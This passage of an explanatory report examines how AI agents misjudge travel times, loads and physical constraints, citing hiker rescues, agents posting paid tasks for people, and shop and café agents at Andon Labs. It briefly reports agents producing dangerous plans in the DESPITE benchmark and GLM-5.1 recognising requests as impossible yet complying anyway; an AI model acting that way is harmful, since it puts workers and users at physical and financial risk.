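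These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many people planned a trip with AI and came home safely. Rescues also happen without AI. Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *2025 Mt. Shasta Wilderness Search & Rescue Statistics* lists nine rescues and two deaths. Meyers counted three incidents involving AI in 2026, and only the August climb led to a rescue. In the Tatras, rescuers helped 55 people in the first week of July, according to Diena.lt's *Lenkijos kalnuose teko gelbėti lietuvius, kurie pasikliovė dirbtiniu intelektu* (2026). If a large share of hikers now use AI to plan, these numbers could be lower than expected.

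People made similar mistakes before chatbots. In May 2019, a man climbed the same route alone, reached the summit at 6 p.m. and got lost on the way down, according to Mount Shasta Avalanche Center records.

### Agents that hire people

When an agent hires people for physical work, its estimates affect their time, pay and safety. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise paid tasks. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, whoever posts the task sets the budget, and people nearby apply.

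So far, agents seem to post only a small share of these tasks. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings collected on May 31, 2026, of which 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots. Of those 72 listings, 75.0% involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings from accounts labelled human. The labels are unverified, and the 72 listings came from only 20 account names, so a few requesters could account for much of the difference.

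YeckehZaare studied what workers had to do to prove they had finished, which can add work not reflected in the price. For example, some listings for online tasks required a trip just to photograph the result. The study didn't test whether the pay or the time allowed was adequate. More than half of the listings had been cancelled, but the public data don't include the reasons. A search found no study that compares the times, pay or loads set by agents with what the jobs required.

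An estimate of working time can leave out travel, which may take longer than the task itself. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an artist in Budapest who paid $70 for someone to hold a sign for two hours, and a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking in circles for ten minutes. The Porto fee comes to €54 an hour, but only about €7.70 an hour (9 ÷ 70 × 60) for someone who travels half an hour each way. A person set the Budapest fee, and the article doesn't establish who set the Porto fee.

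On an open market, workers can ignore a task that pays too little, so an agent that guesses too low may get feedback before any work starts. The option to ignore a task protects workers less when the agent misjudges a load. If a listing describes a 40-kilogram cabinet as a "small parcel", the worker discovers the mistake only after travelling to it.

Employees have less freedom to turn down tasks. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna in charge. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

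At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The missing stove was a hidden constraint, like the car at the car wash. The order had already wasted some money by the time the staff gave feedback, but they stopped the oven plan before it could injure anyone.

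A robot won't reliably object in the same way. It will put the eggs in the oven unless its software includes a rule against it.

### Do tools and feedback make unaided estimates unimportant?

For some quantities, checking against external data nearly eliminates these errors. With map tools, GPT-6 Luna answered almost every LimoBench question correctly, and with timestamps, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of elapsed time were nearly exact. An agent that always makes these checks does not need an accurate first guess.

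But a tool can be wrong outside the conditions it was built for. The Narwhal reports that hikers near Vancouver needed rescue after Google Maps gave them 5 hours and 13 minutes for an 18-kilometre mountain route that can take 8 to 14 hours. Google replied that its walking directions are designed for streets and use standard walking speeds. Naismith's rule gives 5.8 hours (18 ÷ 5 + 1,300 ÷ 600) for the 1,300 metres of ascent that the rescue team reported, so checking Google's estimate against it wouldn't have exposed the problem. Neither estimate allows for scrambling or finding the way.

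Feedback doesn't always expose these errors either. GPT-5's plans in DESPITE almost always reached their goal, but nearly one in five was dangerous, so a report of success would not have revealed the danger. In LiveGeo, the agents had access to information about changes but usually didn't look for it.

This supports the opposing view that tools help only if the agent first recognizes that its estimate is doubtful. Models have been poor at related judgements, such as when to look something up again (TicToc) and when to stop because a necessary tool is missing (FeasiGen), though newer agents may do better.

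Doubt doesn't always stop a model or a person from going ahead, though. GLM-5.1 often identified a request as impossible and complied anyway, and the climbers on Mount Shasta discussed turning back but continued. Developers can require a check whenever a decision depends on a particular kind of estimate, such as a routing call before every journey, whether or not the agent has doubts.

For estimates that are harder to check, an agent could test whether a plausible error would change the plan. Suppose it guesses 20 minutes for the drive to the depot and 16 minutes for everything else. With a typical error factor of 2.6, it would need to multiply the drive guess by about 4.6 to be on time nine times in ten. That gives 93 minutes for the drive and 109 in total. If the depot closes in three hours, the plan still works and the agent can skip the check. If it closes in one hour, the agent has to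 look up the drive time before the user sets off.

This test works even if the model notices nothing suspicious, but it requires a measured typical factor for the kind of estimate involved. No such factor is available for physical effort, or for travel times that current models estimate without tools. The test also works only on numbers, so multiplying the 120 eggs by 4.6 would not have revealed that the café had no stove. To find that out, Mona needed a list of the kitchen's equipment, or an answer from the staff before it placed the order.
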